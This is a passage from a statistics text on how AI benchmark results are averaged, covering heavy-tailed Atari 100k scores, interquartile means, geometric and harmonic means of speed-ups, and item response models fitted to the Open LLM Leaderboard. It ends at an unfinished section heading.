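*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) tested three systems on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which a system has about two hours of play to learn each game. The table shows six of the results for one of the systems, BBF.

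| Game | Random | Human | BBF | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.9 | 30 | 341.6 | 11.7 |
| Demon Attack | 140 | 1,971 | 13,049 | 7.1 |
| Boxing | 0.3 | 12 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 15 | 13.4 | 0.95 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 235.2 | 6,952 | 1,998.5 | 0.26 |
| Private Eye | 26.6 | 69,571 | 33 | 0.0001 |

Scores can't fall much below 0 but can go far above 1, so their distribution has a long right tail. BBF averages 1.97 over all 26 games, about twice the human level, but it beats the human reference in only nine. Four games (the top three in the table and Krull) account for 61% of its total score.

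The length of the tail depends partly on the games' rules and on the human reference. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so even a perfect game gets a normalized score of only 1.17. If the human reference in Breakout had been 60 points, BBF's normalized score would have been 5.8 instead of 11.7.

### Eight scores, one of them extreme

Suppose a system's scores on eight games are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 40. The mean is $43.9/8 \approx 5.5$, although seven of the eight scores are 1.2 or less. The median is 0.6, halfway between 0.5 and 0.7. The interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, leaves out the two lowest and the two highest:

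$$\text{IQM} = \frac{0.3+0.5+0.7+0.9}{4} = 0.6.$$

The top game accounts for 91% of the total. Raising its score by 10%, from 40 to 44, would raise the mean slightly more than doubling the scores on all the other games would.

The usual error bar is no help here. The standard error is 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from −4.2 to 15.2, although no score is below zero. A higher top score wouldn't improve matters. If one of $n$ scores is $X$ and the others are negligible, then

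$$\bar{x} = \frac{X}{n}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{X^2 - X^2/n}{n-1} = \frac{X^2}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{X}{n}.$$

The mean is then exactly one standard error above zero, however large $X$ is.

### Heavy tails and the central limit theorem

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The central limit theorem still holds as long as the variance is finite, but it can take far more items before the average's distribution is close to normal.

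Suppose a system scores 40 on one game in fifty and 0.6 on the rest, across a large population of games. Its true mean is about 1.39. A benchmark of 26 games drawn at random has a 59% chance of including none of the high-scoring games. The average is then 0.6 with a standard error of zero, and there is no sign in the data that the true mean is more than twice as high. At least 183 games are needed to bring the chance of missing every high-scoring game below 2.5%.

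The factor $\rho$ in the Berry–Esseen bound was 1.7 for a system with 80% accuracy on BoolQ. It is 6.9 for this population, so we would need about 53,000 games to get the same bound that BoolQ reaches with 3,270 questions.

Some tails are heavier still. Suppose the share of scores above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$. The behaviour of the average then depends on $\alpha$:

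- If $\alpha$ is above 3, the Berry–Esseen bound applies, and halving it takes four times as many items.
- If $\alpha$ is between 2 and 3, the theorem holds but $\rho$ is infinite, so the bound is useless. At $\alpha = 2.5$, halving the error of the normal approximation takes about sixteen times as many items.
- If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the theorem fails. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the average still settles down, but halving its typical error takes eight times as many items instead of four, and $s/\sqrt{n}$ no longer estimates that error properly.

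Real game scores have finite variance because play eventually stops, but 26 games are too few to tell how heavy the tail of their distribution is.

Atari researchers mostly avoid the problem by treating the games as fixed, so that only the training runs vary. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained each system five times per game, and their published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.07 for BBF's mean on these 26 games. If the games were a random sample of possible games, the standard error would be about 0.56. Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in the same way, but the gap here is much larger than in the GPQA Diamond example. Extreme games also dominate the 0.07 figure, since Demon Attack alone accounts for about half of the underlying variance.

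### Agarwal and colleagues' re-analysis

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) set the current practice. At the time, most researchers trained a system three or five times on each game of Atari 100k, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median of those averages, usually without any estimate of uncertainty. They preferred the median because one high-scoring game could inflate the mean.

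Agarwal and colleagues trained five influential systems 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published rankings were doubtful. For example, the system DER may be better than OTR, contrary to the published figures.

The median was also biased, because the median of noisy game averages differs on average from the median of the true averages. For a system called SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival system. Another test compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised by a fixed percentage. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

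More basically, the median ignores most of the results. A system could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median. The mean has the opposite fault, because one game can dominate it. On a larger benchmark of 55 games, two systems scored above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as the 1.0 a system would get for reaching human level on every game.

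Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead. They pool the scores from all runs of all games, rather than first averaging the runs for each game, and take the mean of the middle half. With 26 games and five runs of each, that is the middle half of 130 scores. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and needed far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

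They compute the intervals with a bootstrap stratified by game. Each round resamples each game's runs separately, so every game stays in the sample with the same number of runs. In their tests, the intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

They also recommend performance profiles, which show the whole distribution. For each threshold $\tau$, a profile gives the share of scores above it:

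$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores above } \tau}{\text{number of scores}}.$$

In the example with eight scores, the profile is 62.5% at a threshold of 0.4, 25% at 1 and 12.5% at 10. If no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean. The strip between 1.2 and 40 is one-eighth high but makes up 4.85 of the total area of 5.49, so a reader can see at once that one game produces most of the average.

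Two other measures are narrower. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1, where a score above the target counts as no shortfall. It is 0.41 in the example. The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one system beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over the games. It doesn't depend on the size of the win.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of systems on the 55 games depended on which of these measures they used. They consider it an open question which measure is best.

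### Results from 2025 and 2026

The interquartile mean and performance profiles have since become standard enough to appear in a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Feigenbaum and colleagues compared BBF with Scaled BBF, a version about five times larger, and with MeanQ-BBF, which trains five BBF networks and averages their estimates. To show what difference the choice of average makes, the table gives the interquartile means they report and the means calculated from their per-game scores.

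| System | Interquartile mean | Mean | Mean without Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 0.84 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Scaled BBF | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 0.96 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

MeanQ-BBF leads BBF by 14% on the interquartile mean but by less than 2% on the mean. Its lead on the mean is that small almost entirely because of Breakout, where it scores 6.4 and BBF scores 11.7. Without Breakout, it leads by 15% on the mean. MeanQ-BBF won on 15 of the 26 games, which also suggests a modest improvement over a range of games.

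Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the interquartile mean to test whether systems can cope with simplified versions of games they have learned. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars the player must avoid have stopped. Every system did significantly worse over the full set of changes to 17 games, and the smallest overall drop was 20%. One system, IMPALA, still had an interquartile mean above human level in the changed games, but that average leaves out the lowest quarter of results, so it does not rule out failure on those.

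### What trimming can hide

In the example with eight scores, the lowest two could both fall to zero without changing the interquartile mean. This is a serious drawback when the hardest tasks matter most. The interquartile mean also leaves out the easiest tasks, where a system may have a real and useful strength.

The trimmed games can also differ between systems. BBF's average of 7.0 in Boxing is in the top quarter of its games and is trimmed, while Scaled BBF's average of 0.74 is in the middle half and is kept. The nine-tenths drop in score therefore has little direct effect on the comparison.

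A method can rank high by interquartile mean and still do badly in one environment. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods for exploring unfamiliar environments, with 20 runs of each method in 13 environments. They measured coverage, the share of the available space that a method visited, averaged over training. One variant of their method came second by interquartile mean, with 0.84. On AntMaze-H, a hard robot maze, its average coverage was 0.09, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 for two older methods that ranked well below it overall.

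By median, the same variant came fifth. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to failed runs on the two hardest mazes, which the interquartile mean trims away. They still defend the interquartile mean as a measure of typical performance that neither tail can dominate. The median can also miss such failures, because AntMaze-H is below the median for every method. The variant's median would have been the same if it had covered none of that maze. The plain mean over the environments puts the variant third, and it would have come second if it had matched the best method on AntMaze-H. Coverage can't exceed 1, so no single environment can inflate the mean, and there is less reason to trim.

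Whether to trim failed runs depends on what the score is for. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on teams of learning systems, presents robustness to "catastrophic seeds" (runs with disastrous random starting points) as an advantage. That makes sense for a researcher who can discard a failed run and train again, but a user who can train only once needs to know how often runs fail.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which 30% of the runs on one task failed, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. In a simplified version, 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 1. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the range starts at 0.24. The interquartile mean is 0.9, because most of the failures are in the lowest quarter of runs, which it removes. If 25% of the runs failed, the interquartile mean would be 1. A performance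 profile would show the failures in both cases.

### When the total matters

The mean is the right summary for someone who has to pay the total, as with the medical costs that Lumley and colleagues studied. If one computing job in a hundred costs as much as all the others together, trimming it from the average would cut the estimated cost per job by about half, but the total bill would stay the same. In such cases, the way to make a noisy mean more reliable is to collect more data about the expensive jobs.

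The total of rescaled Atari scores rarely matters to anyone, because playing one game at 40 times the human level doesn't make up for playing forty others poorly. A mean is easier to justify for running times, but engineers often convert those into ratios first.

### Averaging ratios

A speed-up is the running time of a reference system divided by that of the system being tested, so a speed-up of 2 means the program takes half as long. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives the running times of three computers on two programs. The rows for speed-ups are calculated from these times.

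| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Mean speed-up, reference Computer 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 25.0 |
| Mean speed-up, reference Computer 3 | 10.0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Geometric mean speed-up, reference Computer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Geometric mean speed-up, reference Computer 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |

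With Computer 1 as the reference, the arithmetic mean puts Computer 3 first and Computer 1 last. With Computer 3 as the reference, the order reverses, though no running time has changed. A textbook chapter, *Choosing the Right Mean*, has a similar example in which either of two machines can appear 5.05 times faster than the other, depending on which is the reference.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 that normalized results call for the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ numbers. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the times of two systems on program $i$ and $r_i$ is the time of the reference, the ratio of their geometric mean speed-ups is

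$$\frac{\left(\prod r_i/a_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod r_i/b_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod \frac{b_i}{a_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The reference times cancel, so the choice of reference can't affect the ratio between two systems or their ranking. In the table, Computer 3 is 1.58 times as fast as the others whichever reference is used.

Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". It rates Computers 1 and 2 as equal, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long to finish both programs. He also used an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, with two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X takes 20 and 40 seconds, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y has the longest weighted average time, at 38 seconds, but the lowest weighted geometric mean, which would make it the fastest.

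For Smith, the time needed for a given amount of work is the basic measure of performance. He recommends averaging times arithmetically. For rates, such as operations per second, he recommends the harmonic mean, $n/\sum(1/x_i)$. If each program involves the same amount of work $F$ and takes time $T_i$, its rate is $F/T_i$, and the harmonic mean of the rates is

$$\frac{n}{\sum T_i/F} = \frac{nF}{\sum T_i} = \frac{\text{total work}}{\text{total time}}.$$

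Anyone who wants to compare the result with a reference computer should calculate this total first and normalize afterwards.

Smith's argument is convincing if the programs and their weights match the work a user will do. But many benchmark programs run for a long time only because the designers chose a large input, which gives those programs arbitrary extra weight in the total. When nobody knows the future mix of programs, the geometric mean gives each one's percentage improvement equal weight. It estimates a typical factor of improvement, but doesn't measure how much time a user will save.

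The geometric mean is also less affected by a long right tail, because it averages logarithms. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding systems, 3,837 correct speed-ups had a median of 3.71 and a maximum of 215. The quartiles, 2.08 and 7.21, are each a little less than a factor of 2 from the median, so the middle of the distribution is nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and the geometric mean of 4.11 is close to the median.

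The geometric mean doesn't solve this problem for Atari scores, however. A single zero makes it zero, and it can't be used with negative scores. Scaled BBF's rescaled score in Private Eye is negative because it did worse than random play.

### Speed-ups in current AI benchmarks

Several benchmarks now test AI systems on making programs run faster. For *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested systems on writing the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. They chose the geometric mean because, if one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the arithmetic mean speed-up is 1.25 but the geometric mean is 1. They average over each operation's tests first and then over the operations, using the geometric mean both times, so operations with many tests don't count more.

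Zang and colleagues average speed-up over correct programs only, which makes systems hard to compare. AutoKernel with the model Qwen3.5-27b had the highest average speed-up, 1.02, but solved only 47% of the 210 operations. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 87% and had an average speed-up of 0.78. Claude Code's average may be lower because it includes operations that AutoKernel never solved, so Zang and colleagues warn against ranking systems by speed-up alone. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) also averages over solved tasks only and reports the success rate alongside the average.

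*FormulaCode* (2026) counts a failed attempt as a speed-up of 1, because a user would go back to the original program. A system that doubles the speed of one program and fails on nine then has a geometric mean of $2^{1/10} \approx 1.07$, compared with 2 if the failures are left out.

The type of mean can also change which system leads. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 32 scientific programs to speed up. Their main score is the average share of running time saved, with failures counted as zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on this score with 67.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.4%. Opus led on geometric mean speed-up, 3.94 to 3.83, but that gap is too small to mean much because each system had only one run per task.

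The two measures differ in how they treat very large speed-ups. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the share of time saved only from 90% to 99%, while the geometric mean treats it as equal to going from 1 to 10. The share of time saved is in fact a harmonic mean in another form. If $s_i$ is the speed-up on task $i$ and failures count as 1,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{s_i}\right) = 1-\frac{1}{\text{harmonic mean of the } s_i}.$$

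The harmonic means are therefore about 3.1 for Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus. Failures also affect Opus's averages, because the provider's safety system stopped three of its runs. On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6% of the running time and its geometric mean was about 4.5.

*SWE-fficiency* (2025) divides each system's speed-up by a human expert's speed-up on the same task, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios over 498 tasks. The paper cites Smith to support this choice, but Smith's argument was about rates of work, and he advised against normalizing each benchmark before averaging. The harmonic mean of these ratios corresponds to total time only if the experts' versions of all the programs take equally long to run.

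A harmonic mean is also vulnerable to extremes at the other end of the scale. *SWE-fficiency* sets a minimum ratio of 0.001 for each task to limit this. Even so, a system that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on one would score

$$\frac{498}{497 + 1/0.001} \approx 0.33.$$

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found this problem in the published results. Each system's worst ten tasks, about 2% of the benchmark, accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When they limited the penalty for a very poor result, six of the eight systems they compared changed rank.

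## The Open LLM Leaderboard: whether a total score measures an ability

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked language models by the average of their scores on six benchmarks. Hugging Face started it in 2023 because developers were publishing scores that other people couldn't reproduce. Hugging Face tested every model on the same questions in the same setup, and evaluated more than 11,000 models before archiving the leaderboard.

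The six benchmarks replaced an earlier set in June 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the old benchmarks had become too easy, some models showed signs of having been trained on the questions, and some answer keys contained mistakes.

The table lists the new set of benchmarks. The item counts come from *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026). The average item scores, over about 4,240 models, come from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which used slightly fewer items for most benchmarks and about half as many for MATH.

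| Benchmark | What the items ask for | Items | Average item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as including a keyword | 541 | 0.42 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long texts, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 0.43 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1,192 | 0.30 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of school competitions | 1,324 | 0.12 |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks that were hard for earlier models | 5,761 | 0.49 |
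| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, mostly with ten options per question | 12,032 | 0.34 |

### From items to one number

The leaderboard first averaged the item scores in each benchmark, then rescaled the result so that guessing earns nothing. A staff member gave the exact rule in *Raw results to normalized results*, a forum thread opened by a user called Ilyasch2. If the raw score is $r$ and the expected score from guessing is $c$, the rescaled score is

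$$\max\left(0,\; 100 \times \frac{r-c}{1-c}\right).$$

When a benchmark has subtasks, the rule applies to each subtask, and the benchmark score is their average. MuSR's three subtasks offer two, five and three options, so guessing scores 50%, 20% and 33.3%. A system with raw scores of 60%, 40% and 30% gets 20, 25 and 0, and its MuSR score is 15. The overall score is the average of the six benchmark scores.

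Rescaling corrects for differences in how much guessing earns on each benchmark. The raw averages for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, 30% and 34%, look similar, but guessing earns 25% on GPQA and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, the averages are about 7 and 27. Rescaling can also change which of two systems ranks higher. In Hugging Face's example, system A scores 0 on a benchmark with open answers and 52 on one with two options, while system B scores 10 and 40. A's raw average is 26 and B's is 25. Rescaling sets A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to 0, so A's average falls to 2 and B's to 5.

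The correction is approximate. Because negative results count as zero, a system that guesses still averages about 2.5 points on a subtask of 250 two-option questions. The rule for MMLU-Pro also assumes that every question has ten options, though about 17% have fewer. Users raised this problem in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*.

The leaderboard gives its six benchmarks equal weight, so an item counts for less in a benchmark with more items. One IFEval item moves the overall score by about 0.03 points, while one MMLU-Pro item moves it by about 0.0015 points, a twentieth as much.

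### Three assumptions behind "more capable"

Many readers take the overall score as a measure of how capable a system is. This assumes that all the items depend on a single ability. If following instructions and solving competition problems draw on different abilities, two systems with different strengths can get the same total, and we can't tell from the total which is better at either task.

The items must also be locally independent, meaning that among systems of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more likely. If it does, this suggests that the items are also measuring something other than that ability. This problem differs from that of the clusters in DROP, which made one system's score less precise.

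Suppose some systems tend to answer "yes" and others "no". Let $z$ be a system's tendency to answer "yes", with variance $\sigma_z^2$ across systems, and suppose it adds $z$ to the log-odds of success on items whose answer is "yes" and subtracts $z$ on the others. Among systems of equal ability, the log-odds on two "yes" items then have covariance $+\sigma_z^2$, and those on a "yes" item and a "no" item have covariance $-\sigma_z^2$. Hardy and colleagues show in general that an unmodelled tendency of this kind leaves correlations between the items it affects.

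Finally, each right answer must be equally good evidence of ability. Qu and colleagues object to plain averages for this reason, arguing that items that separate strong systems from weak ones should get more weight and items that systems have seen in training should get less.

### When the number of right answers is enough

Item response models turn these assumptions into formulas. In the Rasch model, a system of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b_i$ correctly with probability

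$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta-b_i}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}}.$$

The GPQA Diamond and AIME examples used extensions of this model to get better error bars. Here its most useful property is what it implies about totals. With local independence, the probability of a whole set of item scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{x_i(\theta-b_i)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}} = e^{\theta\sum x_i}\;\times\;\frac{e^{-\sum x_i b_i}}{\prod\left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)}.$$

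Only the first factor contains both the answers and the ability, and it depends on the answers only through their sum. Two systems with the same number of right answers therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. Statisticians call the sum a sufficient statistic.

In the Rasch model, two systems with the same total on the same items get the same ability estimate, even if one solved harder items. That system must also have missed easier items that the other solved, and the two differences cancel exactly.

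### When it is not enough

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which says how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i(\theta - b_i).$$

The first factor in the product becomes $e^{\theta\sum a_i x_i}$, so the sufficient statistic is now a weighted sum. The most likely ability is the one at which the expected weighted sum, $\sum a_i p_i$, equals the observed one. Here are two systems' results on three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2.

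| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Number right | Weighted sum | Ability, Rasch | Ability, two-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.91 |

The Rasch model gives A and B the same estimated ability, but the two-parameter model puts B far ahead. A third system that solved only item 3 would have a weighted sum of 2 and an estimated ability of 0.92, higher than A's, even though it had half as many right answers as A.

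B leads because item 3 is the most discriminating, not because it is the hardest. If the discriminations were 2, 1 and 0.5, A would have the larger weighted sum, even though B solved the hardest item.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes two systems that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The paper explains that the first system did better on hard items. This accounts for the gap only because those items were also more discriminating.

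The paper's main model has a third parameter, $c_i$, for the chance of a right answer from a system of very low ability:

$$p_i = c_i + (1-c_i)P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Differentiating the log-likelihood now gives each item a weight of $a_iP_i/p_i$, which depends on the system's ability. With $c_i = 0.25$, an item that the system has a good chance of knowing ($P_i = 0.9$) has a weight of $0.97a_i$. An item that is far too hard for the system ($P_i = 0.1$) has a weight of only $0.31a_i$, because a right answer was probably a guess. In this model, a right answer to a harder item therefore counts for less, even when $a_i$ is the same.

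### The sum-score debate

Psychologists have argued about totals for much longer, since most questionnaires and tests add up their items. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, object to the idea that adding is a model-free calculation. In a factor model, each item score is

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\nu_i$ is a constant, $\eta$ is the ability, $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the item's link to it and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\psi_i$. The best estimate of $\eta$ weights each item by $\lambda_i/\psi_i$. A plain sum gives every item the same weight, and McNeish and Wolf identify it with a model in which all the $\lambda_i$ are equal and all the $\psi_i$ are equal. Researchers may use that model, they say, but they should justify it as they would any other.

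Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) defended the total in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. They argued mainly that the total orders people correctly under many item response models, including those in which it loses information. For right-or-wrong items, this requires a single ability, local independence, and a chance of success that never falls as ability rises. The curve relating ability to success on each item can otherwise have any shape.

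The reason is short. Let $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$ be the odds of success on item $i$, and let $e_k$ be the sum of the products of the odds over all groups of $k$ items. The chance of exactly $k$ right answers is $e_k\prod(1-p_i)$, so

$$\frac{P(k+1 \text{ right})}{P(k \text{ right})} = \frac{e_{k+1}}{e_k}.$$

Newton's inequalities imply that raising the odds on any item never lowers this ratio. Greater ability raises the odds on every item, so a higher total is always evidence of greater ability.

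The theorem compares all systems with one right answer to all systems with two, and it allows individual exceptions, so the system that solved only item 3 doesn't contradict it. Among systems of ability 0 with exactly one right answer, only about 5% would have solved item 3. Sijtsma and colleagues add that a total's value ultimately depends on how well it predicts outcomes that people care about.

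McNeish (2024) replied in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. He had no major disagreement with the mathematics but doubted that it would improve research. A correct order is not always enough, because comparing groups or measuring change also requires the sizes of the differences to be meaningful. It is also hard to show that a total reflects a single construct using only the few assumptions that make totals attractive.

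Mislevy, whose work on test design ECBD draws on, asked in the title of his 2024 comment whether sum scores are a great accomplishment or "intuitive test theory". He treats a score as evidence, so its value depends on the inference it has to support.

In their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024), Sijtsma and colleagues accepted that fitting an item response model can be sensible before using either kind of score. They argued that different methods often give similar results, and that large disagreements may point to a poorly developed theory of what the test measures. Many decisions, such as pass or fail, need only a rough ordering. Totals are easier to communicate, while latent abilities are technical tools for tasks like adaptive testing, in which each person gets different items.

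Both sides have a point about the leaderboard. People use it mostly to rank systems, which the ordering theorem supports. But the theorem covers a plain count of right answers, and the overall score gives some items twenty times the weight of others. Picking the best of several thousand systems also requires much finer distinctions than deciding pass or fail, and anyone who plots scores against model size is comparing differences, as McNeish warned. Above all, the theorem requires a single ability and local independence, which researchers can check with item scores.

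### Is there one ability?

Hardy and colleagues ran this check on 4,287 systems submitted to the leaderboard by March 2025. They could not feasibly fit models to all the items at once, so they drew small samples of items from each benchmark 400 times, and each time fitted six rival structures to the same sample.

The table shows two of their measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 0 for a structure that explains the correlations between items no better than assuming there are none, and 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers conventionally call 0.95 or more a good fit. The AUC is calculated on answers held back from the fitting, and is the chance that a structure gives a higher prediction to a right answer than to a wrong one.

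| Structure | What links the items | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmarks | Six unrelated abilities | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Single ability | One ability | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One general ability acting through six narrower ones | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Correlated abilities | Six related abilities | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | One general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.80 | 0.95 |
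| Correlated bifactor | One general ability plus six related ones | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The structure with six unrelated abilities fits by far the worst, so the benchmarks clearly have a lot in common. Yet this structure predicts individual answers as well as any other, presumably because a system's answers to other items in the same benchmark are enough to predict them. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks share a common ability.

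A single ability falls short too. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, where the chance of success on item $j$ in benchmark $k$ depends on a general ability $\theta_0$ and a benchmark-specific one $\theta_k$:

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = a_{j0}\,\theta_0 + a_{jk}\,\theta_k - b_j.$$

It fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the item samples, though with thousands of systems even a slight improvement is statistically significant. No structure reached the conventional CFI threshold. Such thresholds come from much smaller studies, and Hardy and colleagues caution against applying them strictly to a dataset this large.

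Local independence failed under all six structures. For each pair of items, Hardy and colleagues tested whether the fit would improve if the two could stay correlated after accounting for ability, and some pairs were still linked even in the best-fitting structures. They also shuffled the items among the benchmarks and found that flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark names explain only part of how the items group together.

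The specific abilities are also hard to measure. With the small item samples, the general ability had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 means no measurement error. The abilities specific to IFEval and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, and those specific to the other four benchmarks were between 0.25 and 0.29. A small sample of BBH items, for example, therefore measures little that is particular to BBH once the general ability is removed.

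### Ability or size?

The general ability rises strongly with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a language model. Hardy and colleagues compared two ways of estimating this trend. For leaderboard scores, they let the slope $\beta$ vary with the benchmark, the architecture, the contributor who submitted the system and the way the system was tuned. If $V$ is the total variance of the slope across these sources, its reliability is

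$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+V} = 0.53.$$

The average trend is thus hardly larger than the variation around it. For the general ability the corresponding figure is 0.97.

Hardy and colleagues note that the two figures are not directly exchangeable. In the second, $V$ is the variation of the slope between samples of items, and there is only one ability, so differences between benchmarks can't add to $V$ as they do in the first. Terms involving the benchmark make up about 53% of $V$ for the leaderboard scores. Without them, the first figure would rise from 0.53 to about 0.70. The general ability may well have a steadier relation to size than the scores do, but some of the gap between the figures comes from how they are defined.

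The link with size also makes it unclear what the general ability is. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which also used the leaderboard's data, Kearns (2025) argues that abilities extracted from benchmark scores often stand in for model size. People have no comparable design parameter, so psychologists' methods don't account for one. When Kearns instead let size influence the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores with some measurement error, a dominant factor that had looked like a proxy for size disappeared.

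A common factor that correlates with model size can still be an ability, since larger models may be more capable. But the same correlations would appear if larger models were better at several separate things, and how well a statistical model fits the scores can't show which explanation is right.

### Seven answers apart

In the Rasch and two-parameter models, a system with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Real systems don't follow this rule. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 systems to the 5,761 BBH items. OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B got 64.97% right and Smaug Llama-3-70B got 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about the order of three objects.

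Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration. With more than 900,000 possible pairs, some reversals between tasks would occur by chance even if a single ability explained everything.

They give more convincing evidence from Web of Lies, a BBH task with yes/no answers. BgGPT got all 122 "yes" items right and all 128 "no" items wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Both scored close to 50%. The leaderboard's rescaling works well here, giving them 0 and 2.4 points. It works less well on another task, Navigation, where 145 of the 250 answers are "no", so a system that always answers "no" gets 16 points.

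To find such patterns without knowing them in advance, Luo and colleagues added a map to the Rasch model. System $m$ has a position $z_m$ on a plane, item $i$ has a position $w_i$, and

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. The closer a system is to an item, the better its chance. In Navigation, the "yes" items and the "no" items formed two separate groups on the map, although the model had no information about the correct answers.

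The map captures more than noise. In a separate test with 100 systems, Luo and colleagues started with a baseline that gave each system its own success rate for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials.

They then estimated how much each system's tendencies towards particular answers affected its score, and removed that effect. A variant of Phi-3-mini had 3,253 right answers, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters had 3,239. After the adjustment, the Phi-3-mini variant fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These are extreme cases, and the median change was 61 places.

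The new ranking is not necessarily the true one. Luo and colleagues scored the multiple-choice answers of 17 systems in two ways, by the option's letter and by its text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for tendencies towards particular letters lowered the correlation to 0.88, though scoring by text is only one possible reference.

### How often rankings by average and by ability agree

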